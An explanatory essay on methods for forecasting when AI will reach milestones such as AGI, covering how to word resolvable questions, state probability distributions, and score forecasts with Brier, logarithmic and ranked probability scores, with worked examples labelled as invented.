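# Reducing uncertainty about AI timelines: quantification, decomposition, aggregation and signposts

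## The four methods and what it means to reduce uncertainty

An AI timeline assigns probabilities to the dates at which artificial intelligence (AI) might reach a stated milestone. Governments, companies and individuals plan around these dates. A regulator has to decide when to hire people who can test advanced systems, a funder whether to pay for research that will take ten years, and a student whether a doctorate will still be worth having when they finish. The people they might ask disagree by decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The research group AI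 Impacts surveyed AI researchers at the end of 2024. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Forecasters have four main methods for doing better than a guess. They can state probabilities as numbers that someone will later score, break the question into parts, combine many people's estimates, and name in advance the events that should change their minds. Most of the experience with these methods comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to a date that may be decades away.

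### Terms

Some of the spread comes from people forecasting different events. *Transformative AI* means AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most mental work, though writers draw the line in different places. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a study for the grant-maker then known as Open Philanthropy, shows how much definitions can vary. Under one, a machine must be able to do 95% of listed occupations as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. Under another, it must be able to do 70% of occupations, after at most twelve months of training, and cost no more than a person. A forecaster could give dates many years apart for the two without contradicting herself.

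A forecaster's *median* is the year by which she puts the chance at 50%. Her 10th and 90th *percentiles* are the years by which she puts it at 10% and 90%, and the range between them is her 80% interval. The median alone doesn't show how wide that interval is. Two people can share a median of 2035 when one has an interval from 2031 to 2041 and the other from 2028 to 2100.

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who gives 30% to each of a hundred events, thirty of which then happen, is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, because the forecasts do not distinguish those thirty from the rest.

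An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures present systems, but forecasters rely on it heavily. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the first version of one well-known model used coding time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to predict when an automated programmer would arrive.

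### Where the list comes from

Two years before his Open Philanthropy study, Muehlhauser had discussed the four methods together in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He began with a 2009 conversation in which the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. If Yudkowsky was right, there was urgent work to do, whereas Aaronson's estimate left time to attend to other problems first. Muehlhauser found little evidence that could decide between them. Most surveys had reached enthusiasts. Trends in computing hardware were regular but left out software, where progress was irregular. Disruptions ranging from social collapse to a race between states might also slow AI development or speed it up.

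He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or that it was more than 100 years away. He thought this constrained his own distribution "quite a lot". The constraint is weaker than that suggests, because it only requires more than 30% of the probability to fall after 2043 and more than 30% to fall before 2113. A distribution with a median of 2030 can meet both conditions, and so can one with a median of 2200.

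Muehlhauser proposed the four methods as a way to go beyond declaring ignorance. He took three of them from a 2012 *Foreign Policy* article by Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who study political forecasting. Explicit quantification lets forecasters be scored and learn from their scores. Signposting identifies observable events that would count for or against a scenario. Aggregation is useful because an average forecast often beats most of the forecasts that went into it. Muehlhauser added decomposition, quoting the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's 1968 advice to "decompose a complex problem into simpler problems", think straight about each, and join the results. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence also tells its analysts to break problems into parts and write the parts down, because the number of possible pairwise relationships among *n* variables is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which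 is 10 for five variables and 28 for eight.

Horowitz and Tetlock's ideas should be applied to AI with some caution, because they were writing about *Global Trends*, a series in which the US National Intelligence Council looks 15 to 20 years ahead in world politics. An extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) shows that they doubted how far anyone could beat chance at that range. In another extract, in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible*, they warn that learning from keeping score requires organisational patience and may take decades. A forecaster whose own median is 2032 doesn't have that long, so she would need to keep score on questions that resolve much sooner than the one she cares about.

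### Narrower, better calibrated, quicker to respond

"Reducing uncertainty" can mean making a probability distribution narrower, better calibrated, or quicker to respond to evidence. Most people think of narrowing it, which is also the easiest of the three to do without learning anything.

Whether narrowing a forecast improves it depends on whether the argument for narrowing it is good. A hypothetical forecaster spreads 80% of her probability evenly over the forty years from 2030 to 2069, or 2% a year. A persuasive argument then leads her to put the same 80% on 2030 to 2037, at 10% a year, and to spread the other 20% over the following century, at 0.2% a year. If the milestone arrives in 2033, her new forecast gave the true year five times as much probability as her old one, but if it arrives in 2045, the new forecast gave it only a tenth as much, even though the distribution is equally narrow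 in both cases.

Better calibration may not narrow a forecast, and an overconfident forecaster needs a wider range. Forecasters can also be well calibrated by giving vague answers. When a researcher surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s about machines with adult human intelligence, the most common answer was "more than 50 years". Muehlhauser pointed out in his essay for MIRI that this was on course to be correct, but that it covered both several decades and several thousand years. Calibration also cannot be checked on a single milestone, which happens only once and so has no frequency to compare with a probability. The evidence has to come from a forecaster's other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group he scored had expected slower progress than occurred.

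A forecaster who responds faster to evidence can reach a more accurate estimate sooner, even if the range stays just as wide. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An Automated Coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. But a forecast can also change without new evidence. In 2015 Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years and admitted that if he forgot the figure and was asked again, he might well answer 15 to 90. He had also noticed that when he seemed to change someone's mind about one part of their reasoning, their overall date rarely moved, which suggests that the date had never been based on the reasoning. Public estimates are subject to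 other pressures too. Hassabis estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two or three years within the following twelve months. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

Honest work can also leave a range wider than before. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, whether a year of new data would shrink its uncertainty. The answer was that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily grow, because a later date smears the probability over more years. Both halves of that answer follow from an identity in probability theory. If *T* is the date and *X* the evidence to come, then

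Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | *X*)] + Var(E[*T* | *X*]).

The variance of the distribution today equals the average variance after new evidence arrives plus the variance of the revised means. New evidence therefore cannot widen the distribution on average, although a particular piece of evidence can.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster sees two routes to the milestone. She gives 80% to a fast route ending in the four years from 2027 to 2030 and 20% to a slow one ending in the forty years after that, with each year on a route equally likely. The middle half of her distribution runs from early 2028 to late 2030, a range of two and a half years. She then learns that the fast route has hit an obstacle, and she swaps the weights. The middle half now runs from 2033 to 2058, so her range is ten times as wide even though she knows more than she did.

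### Ignorance and undecided choices

Research can remove some of the uncertainty in a timeline, for example by measuring how much labour present systems save or checking whether a trend has held. Some uncertainty will remain because the date also depends on decisions people have yet to make. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year, "absent any slowing down". In the same interview, Christiano urges AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, which would be a slowdown of the kind his forecast assumes will not happen.

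A forecaster can handle this by estimating each part separately. Suppose she accepts Christiano's estimate of one third and sees a 40% chance (an invented figure) of a slowdown that would rule out the event within the year. Her overall probability is then 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%. More research on AI might change the one-third estimate. The 40% is a judgement about companies and governments, and those who can bring about a pause should not treat it as a fact to discover. Choices can also bring the date forward. Muehlhauser's 2013 list of disruptions included a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, and two years later he thought industry investment had arguably been passing such a point when he wrote the list.

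The forecast may itself influence the choice. Jon Western, a scholar of international relations, raised this objection to Horowitz and Tetlock in Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). He argued that if policymakers act on a picture of the future, they may change the future and make the picture wrong, so accuracy is a doubtful measure of the picture's worth. For example, a warning of early AI that led to a pause would look like a bad forecast afterwards. Making the forecast explicitly conditional on no pause is a partial remedy, since a pause would then void the forecast instead of refuting it.

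Undiscovered ideas are another obstacle. In the early 1920s David Hilbert, who knew mathematics as well as anyone alive, told an audience that all of them would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none would see a proof of a certain result about an irrational power. The result he expected last came first, a few years later. Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser told the story.

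### The order in which a forecaster uses the methods

Quantification comes first because the other methods need numbers and because vague words lose information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that coarsening numerical probabilities in foreign-policy forecasts consistently made them less accurate. After defining the milestone and writing down a first probability distribution, the forecaster decomposes the question to see which part contributes most of the uncertainty. Then she aggregates, comparing and combining her estimate with other people's. She forms her own estimate first, because one copied from the group would add no information. Next she sets signposts. For this step, Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed combining scenarios with forecasts, as Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes, because scenarios alone give too broad a view of the future and forecasts alone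 give too narrow a view. The forecaster uses the scenarios to decide which events to assign probabilities to. Finally, she updates her estimate as those events occur or fail to occur, which usually requires revisiting the earlier steps.

### Planning across a broad range of dates

There is a respectable case for accepting a wide range of dates instead of trying to narrow it. Informed people still disagree after looking at much the same evidence, so anyone who adopts a narrow range must suppose that many of them are wrong. The uncertainty will probably last until the milestone is close, when only blunt responses remain. On this view, planners should divide their efforts between work for an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, and work that is useful only if there is more time. They should not plan only for the most convenient date in the range. Long projects keep more of their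 value than one might expect. If a planner gives a 25% chance to arrival within six years, an institute that needs six years to produce results keeps about three quarters of its expected value. By the time of a late arrival, governments, leading companies and the public mood would also have changed, which counts against plans fitted closely to the present.

Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Yet Patel reports that they did not consider the gap huge, since either probability is high enough to warrant a serious plan.

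Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. A precaution that costs *c* and averts a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds *c*/*L*. Suppose the loss is 100. A precaution that costs 5 is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so both men should take it without needing to agree on dates. A precaution that costs 40 is worth taking only above 40%, so they would disagree about whether to take it. The same is likely to be true of expensive measures that are hard to reverse, such as halting training this year instead of in three years. Erdil does think it is too early to pause, though the date may not be his only reason.

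Planners still need forecasts even if they stay flexible. CNAS (2017), a think tank on US security policy, argued that organisations don't have to choose between investing in agility and investing in prediction, because prediction can support agility. Planners who spread their efforts over many possible dates also need probabilities, if only to decide how much effort to give each date.

Horowitz and Tetlock argued that a government which routinely makes multibillion-dollar decisions should spend millions on improving its forecasts, even if it were 80 or 90% sure that no improvement was possible. Western doubted that policymakers would gain much from marginal improvements, and in Duck of Minerva he worried that a more expensive exercise would give them an unfounded sense of accuracy. He is right when the probability is far from the point where the decision would change. For the precaution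 that costs 40, moving from 5% to 8% makes no difference. But someone at 38% who might learn that the figure should be 45% has good reason to pay for the research.

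## Writing the question and stating a probability distribution

In this invented example, five forecasters meet at the start of 2027 to estimate when an AI system will have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person one working month, or 167 hours. Their probabilities that this will happen by the end of 2030 are 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%. Before concluding that they disagree sharply about AI, they should check that they are all forecasting the same event.

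### From a milestone to a question someone can settle

A good milestone is observable and matters to the decision, but it is often hard to get both. People could argue for years about whether AI had transformed the economy. A test score is easy to check but may matter little. The team's milestone, a system that could do a month of programming by itself, is a compromise. Such a system would change whom software companies hire, and testers could in principle measure that ability.

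The team then writes the *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide whether and when the event has happened. It has to define "a skilled person", because a month's work for a newcomer to a project might take its original programmer a week. It also has to decide whether the system gets one attempt or a hundred, whether its running costs matter, and whether a result that a company keeps to itself counts. Finally, it decides whether testers must use tasks that take a month or may extrapolate from results on shorter ones. The team settles on an engineer new to the project, one attempt per task, any running cost, a public result and month-long tasks.

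The criteria should also specify which date counts, because judges may take months to agree that a system qualifies. *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses the day a public report first describes the system and its abilities, even if the judgement comes later. The team copies that rule.

Then the team names the source that will settle the question. METR is the obvious choice because it already publishes time horizons at an 80% success rate, but by 2030 it may have no month-long tasks or may have stopped publishing. A question about the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ran into a similar problem. The contest offered a silver award, which nobody ever won, for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and it had reportedly ended by 2020. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a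 silver medal* (2021) still opened in September 2021. Five people forecast it, with a median of July 2031. It eventually resolved as "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a prize to award, which left no way to tell whose forecast was best.

Metaculus's question about general AI relied on the same prize more cautiously. It requires a Turing test "of the type that would win" the silver award, so the criterion can still be applied if the contest ends. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. That guarantees an answer but gives the author a lot of influence over it. The invented team names three judges in advance, who will apply the written criteria to the best public evidence if METR cannot. If no two judges agree, the question is void.

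Finally, the team states its assumptions. Forecasters often assume, without saying so, that there will be no major war or new regulation and that progress will be as fast as feasible. As a result, two people can seem to disagree when they hold the same beliefs about the technology. For example, one member might give 80% on the assumption that nothing slows AI down. Another might agree with that figure but see a one-in-three chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the probability to 20%. Her overall figure is then 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20%, or 60%. To avoid this confusion, the team agrees that its five probabilities will be unconditional, so each includes the chance of war, regulation and a deliberate slowdown.

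A conditional forecast is still useful, but its condition needs resolution criteria too. "No regulation" is unusable because some regulation of AI already exists. A judge could check the condition "no law in force before 2031 that limits the computing power used in training". "As fast as feasible" is worse than "no regulation" because progress could always have been a little faster, so anyone whose forecast failed could say that the condition had not held.

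### Three milestones in current use

Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" began under the title "Artificial General Intelligence". In its early wording, Metaculus required a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The system must

- reliably pass the Loebner type of Turing test;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret;
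- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be unified enough to explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem, for example, so four specialised programs joined together would not qualify.

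Because a system has to pass all four tests, the date depends on whichever it passes last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one with an adversary. Commercial priorities can also cause delay, since a company with a capable system has little business reason to withhold SAT papers from its training data or to have it play an Atari game from 1984. A confident and credible statement from the developers would be enough, but they would have to be willing to make one.

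The second milestone comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with top-ranked records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition is far more demanding than the four Metaculus tests. A footnote to the same publication instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which may be much harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional.

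The panel forecasts when more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists, not when the system will arrive. This makes the question possible to score, but each panelist must predict her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much this can matter on another of the panel's questions. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster who believes rapid progress is 23% likely might expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If she has to predict the *share* of panelists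 instead, titotal calculates that her best answer is about 35% when the scoring penalises squared errors and 20% when it penalises absolute errors. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected its report but defended the format, arguing that a panel vote, unlike a private belief about progress, can be scored later.

The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is narrower than either of these because it concerns only software engineering. Its definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers or its coding AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to infer the answer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the milestone as "full automation of coding", but a company could meet the definition without fully automating its coding. For example, a company that would keep half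 its software output without its engineers and only 40% without AI would rather lose the engineers, so it would meet the definition while half its output still depended on people.

The group's earlier milestone was much harder to reach. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can run 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, using 5% of the company's computing power. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Forecasts for the two milestones therefore cannot be compared directly.

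### How far wording can move a date

Forecasts for these milestones are more than twenty years apart. Kokotajlo's revised median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, while the panel's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Different people made the two forecasts, so wording explains only part of the gap.

Metaculus allows a closer comparison, because it also has a harder question about the first "general AI system". According to Longterm Wiki, that system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a model car, average at least 90% on a broad academic test, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032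 for the harder one. A reader who saw only the words "general AI" could have quoted either date.

Wording can change a probability just as much over short periods. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted to forecast whether an AI-created song would be a hit. He asked whether "AI-created" covered a human composition with an AI singer, or an AI draft that people had rewritten. His estimates ranged from about 80% to 5%, depending on the answer.

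### Giving the whole distribution

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can state her distribution as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles or as probabilities for fixed years. A hypothetical forecaster might give percentiles of 2028, 2033 and 2060, and probabilities of 25% by the end of 2030, 70% by 2040 and 90% by 2060. She should try both formats, because AI researchers have given different dates depending on which one a survey used. If her own answers don't match, she will see where she hasn't thought the question through.

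She should also say how much probability she gives to "never". Her distribution leaves 10% after 2060, which she might divide into 6% for a later arrival and 4% for none. Many published distributions leave this unclear. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) displayed a median of May 2027, with the middle half running from December 2025 to May 2030. It put 1.5% after 2200, which covers both a very late arrival and no arrival.

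An average date does not exist once "never" has any probability. To calculate a mean, a forecaster multiplies each date by its probability and adds up the results. "Never" has no date to multiply. If she treats it as infinitely far away and gives it probability *q*, then

E[*T*] = (1 − *q*) × E[*T* | it happens] + *q* × ∞,

which is infinite however small *q* is. Putting in a distant year instead does not help. If a forecaster gives 90% to 2035 and 10% to never, counting "never" as the year 2200 produces a mean of 2051, and counting it as the year 3000 produces a mean of 2131. Her median is 2035 either way. The variance has the same problem, so it too makes sense only for a distribution that assumes the event will happen. Percentiles survive as long as enough probability falls on real dates, though someone who gives 15% to never has no 90th percentile and should say so.

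Assuming that an event will happen can make a forecast look earlier than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts give a 25% chance that this recognition comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between those years. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the individual experts' products.

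### Using yearly chances to check the answers

People often find it easier to judge the chance in a single year. If the chance is *f* in each year, provided that the event has not already happened, the probability that it happens within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

The term (1 − *f*)^*T* is the probability that the event does not happen in any of the *T* years. At a constant 10% a year, the event has a 34% chance of happening within 4 years and a 93% chance within 25.

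Suppose a forecaster says that the chance is about 10% a year for the foreseeable future, and also that she is 50% confident of seeing the event within 25 years. These estimates are inconsistent, because the formula gives a 93% chance within 25 years at 10% a year. She might reply that the 10% applies only to the next four years. The yearly chance would then have to drop to about 1.3% for the other 21 years to give 50% overall. That is coherent, and even reasonable if she expects a boom in AI investment to end around 2030, but she now has to defend a claim about the boom that she had not made before.

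The same calculation also works backwards for the invented team, whose forecasts cover the four years from 2027 to 2030. The last column shows what each member would have to believe about 2036 if the yearly chance stayed constant.

| Probability by end of 2030 (invented) | Constant yearly chance | Implied probability by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% |
| 60% | 20% | 90% |
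| 30% | 9% | 59% |
| 10% | 3% | 23% |

Members don't have to accept a constant rate, and most people probably expect the yearly chance to change as AI systems improve. The table is useful because it gives each member something to object to. The member at 95% may think 53% is far too high for 2027. If he lowers that year to 10%, he needs about 62% in each of the next three years to stay at 95%, and he should be able to explain the jump.

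Some answers are inconsistent whatever the forecaster assumes about rates. The probability of arrival by 2040 cannot be lower than the probability by 2035. The probability by 2060 and the probability of "never" cannot add up to more than 100%. A harder milestone also cannot be more likely than an easier one that it includes. If every system that can do month-long tasks can also do eight-hour tasks, the team's probability for eight-hour tasks by any given year must be at least as high as its probability for month-long tasks.

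### What is lost when words replace numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague, even when readers understand the words perfectly.

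Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Friedman and colleagues sorted the probabilities into the categories that intelligence analysts use and replaced each with the midpoint of its category. Phrases such as "we judge" amount to two categories, likely and unlikely, so 60% and 95% both become 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence amount to three categories. They then calculated how much these replacements raised the forecasters' Brier scores, which measure squared error, so a higher score is worse.

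| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Seven in official US use | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

These are average increases in error. The medians are mostly smaller, at 22% for all forecasters with two categories and 142% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their error was small before rounding. If a forecaster gives 98% to an event that happens and rounding turns this into 75%, her squared error rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much.

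Most people's forecasts lose the most accuracy when they are rounded into two or three categories, while seven categories are nearly as good as exact percentages. The average superforecaster could use about eleven. Practice and training in probability were associated with more useful precision, but education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. Precision did not always help at the extremes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the whole group's most extreme forecasts into the end categories of the seven-part scale, the median error fell slightly, which suggests that many people who said 99% would have been just as accurate saying 93%.

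These questions had much shorter horizons than questions about AI timelines. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts that run for several years. Within the tournament, precision helped longer-range forecasts broadly as much as shorter ones. But a forecaster can learn a lot about an election two months away, while she may know so little about 2050 that the difference between her 60% and her 65% is noise, and the study provides no evidence that this difference is meaningful.

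The case for stating a probability as a number is stronger than the case for trusting the number's last digit. Kennedy's misunderstanding could have happened just as easily if the invasion had been years away, and a reader can round 60% to "likely" but cannot recover 60% from the word. Vague words can also hide larger differences over decades than over months. In the official US list, "remote" covers probabilities from 1% to 5%. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, someone who calls that annual chance remote could mean a 22% chance within 25 years or a 72% chance.

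## Scoring forecasts and learning from the scores

Once a forecaster has written down a probability, anyone can later use a formula called a scoring rule to grade it against what happened. Different rules penalise different mistakes, so the choice of rule affects which forecasters look good.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* of a yes-or-no forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers, including *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), double these figures, so their scale runs from 0 to 2. The *logarithmic score* is −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is also 0 for a perfect forecast but has no upper limit.

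Suppose that A gives an event a 2% chance and B gives it 10%.

| | A says 2% | B says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Log score if it happens | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 0.02 | 0.11 |

If the event happens, both forecasts get very bad Brier scores, with B's only slightly better. Their log scores differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because B gave the event five times as much probability.

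This matters most for rare events with serious consequences. If the true chance was 10%, A's forecast of 2% adds 0.0064 to A's expected Brier score, the same amount as forecasting 58% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for A's error is about 6.5 times as large as for the other. The log score usually reflects a planner's priorities better here, because a precaution worth taking only above 5% is justified at 10% but not at 2%, whereas few decisions depend on the difference between 50% and 58%.

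The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, and no later success can offset it. Organisers can forbid forecasts below 1%, but then they can't distinguish a forecaster who believes 1% from one who believes 0.01%, and for a catastrophe that difference may matter most. Neither formula accounts for how large a loss an event would cause, so anyone who cares more about some events than others has to weight them separately.

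Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a natural-looking rule that fails this test: the score is simply the probability given to the correct outcome, and higher is better. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports *p* then expects 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. That is highest when *p* is 1, so she should claim to be certain. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects

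*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A badly designed prize can undo this. If only the best of a hundred forecasters wins anything, an honest forecaster will probably finish behind someone who exaggerated and was lucky, so she has a reason to exaggerate too.

### Scoring a distribution over dates

For dates, the usual choice is the *continuous ranked probability score*. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the event has happened by time *t*, and *T* is when it actually happens, the score is

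∫ (*F*(*t*) − **1**[*t* ≥ *T*])² d*t*,

where **1**[*t* ≥ *T*] is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. This is the Brier score for "will it have happened by now?", added up over every date.

For example, a forecaster gives a milestone 10% by the end of 2028, 30% by 2029, 60% by 2030, 80% by 2031 and 100% by 2032. It arrives in 2030. Counting in whole years, her errors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.30. Someone who had named 2032 with certainty would score 2, because he was off by two years. The log score would give him the same infinite penalty whether he had named 2032 or 2090.

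Giving some probability to "never" causes the same problem for this score as it does for averages. If a forecaster gives "never" a 4% chance, her score grows by 0.04² every year after the event, indefinitely, so the organisers need to stop counting at a fixed date. The score is also measured in years, so a question about decades can outweigh one about months. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, introduced a version that does not depend on the scale.

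### Separating calibration from discrimination

An average Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, but the two can be separated. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts using only three probabilities, and half of the events happen.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 40 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.4 | 40 × (0.2 − 0.5)² = 3.6 |
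| 50% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 40 × (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.4 | 40 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 3.6 |

The last column compares how often the events in each row happened with the overall rate of 50%. Dividing the two columns' totals by 100 gives 0.008 and 0.072. The Brier score is then

0.25 + 0.008 − 0.072 = 0.186,

where 0.25 is the score for giving every event the overall rate.

This forecaster is overconfident, and she could correct this without learning more about the events. Saying 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90% would lower her score to 0.178. Most of her advantage over someone who always says 50% comes from knowing which events are more likely, and that skill is harder to teach.

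### What training and practice achieve

The main evidence that forecasters can be taught comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose questions usually concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that training lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over a control group in each of the tournament's four years. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% has an average Brier score of 0.16, and a 6 to 11% improvement would put her level with a calibrated forecaster who always says 82 or 83%.

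The project assigned the training at random, so the gain is unlikely to reflect more motivated people signing up for it. The lessons covered calibration, common biases, averaging several estimates and starting from how often similar events have happened. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that when trained forecasters labelled the principles behind their forecasts, only the last of these, the use of comparison classes, had a significant positive correlation with success. This principle is hard to apply to AI timelines because people disagree about which past events resemble the arrival of transformative AI.

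The evidence on practice is weaker because forecasters chose how much to practise. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), the best forecasters deliberated longer, updated more often and saw forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice, but skilled people may simply enjoy practising. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined predictions of the results of 100 research projects. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than others, but repeat forecasters in general were not. People who were more confident in their accuracy also tended to be less accurate, which is a reason to keep score rather than rely on a feeling of having improved.

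Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, question even the training result. An ordinary tournament score averages a forecaster's errors from the day of her first forecast, so she can do better by waiting until the answer is clearer. They rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions using rules that account for timing, and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight as they define it. They give late errors more weight because late forecasts are easier to get right. Someone planning for AI might prefer the opposite weighting, because an accurate warning is more useful when it comes early. Their objection to rewarding delay still holds and is especially relevant to long-running questions, where a forecaster could wait for years.

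### One milestone gives only one score

Forecasters can learn from scores when they have many of them. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses, and Good Judgment's tournament seasons, which lasted about nine months, had more than 100. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be scored against at most one arrival.

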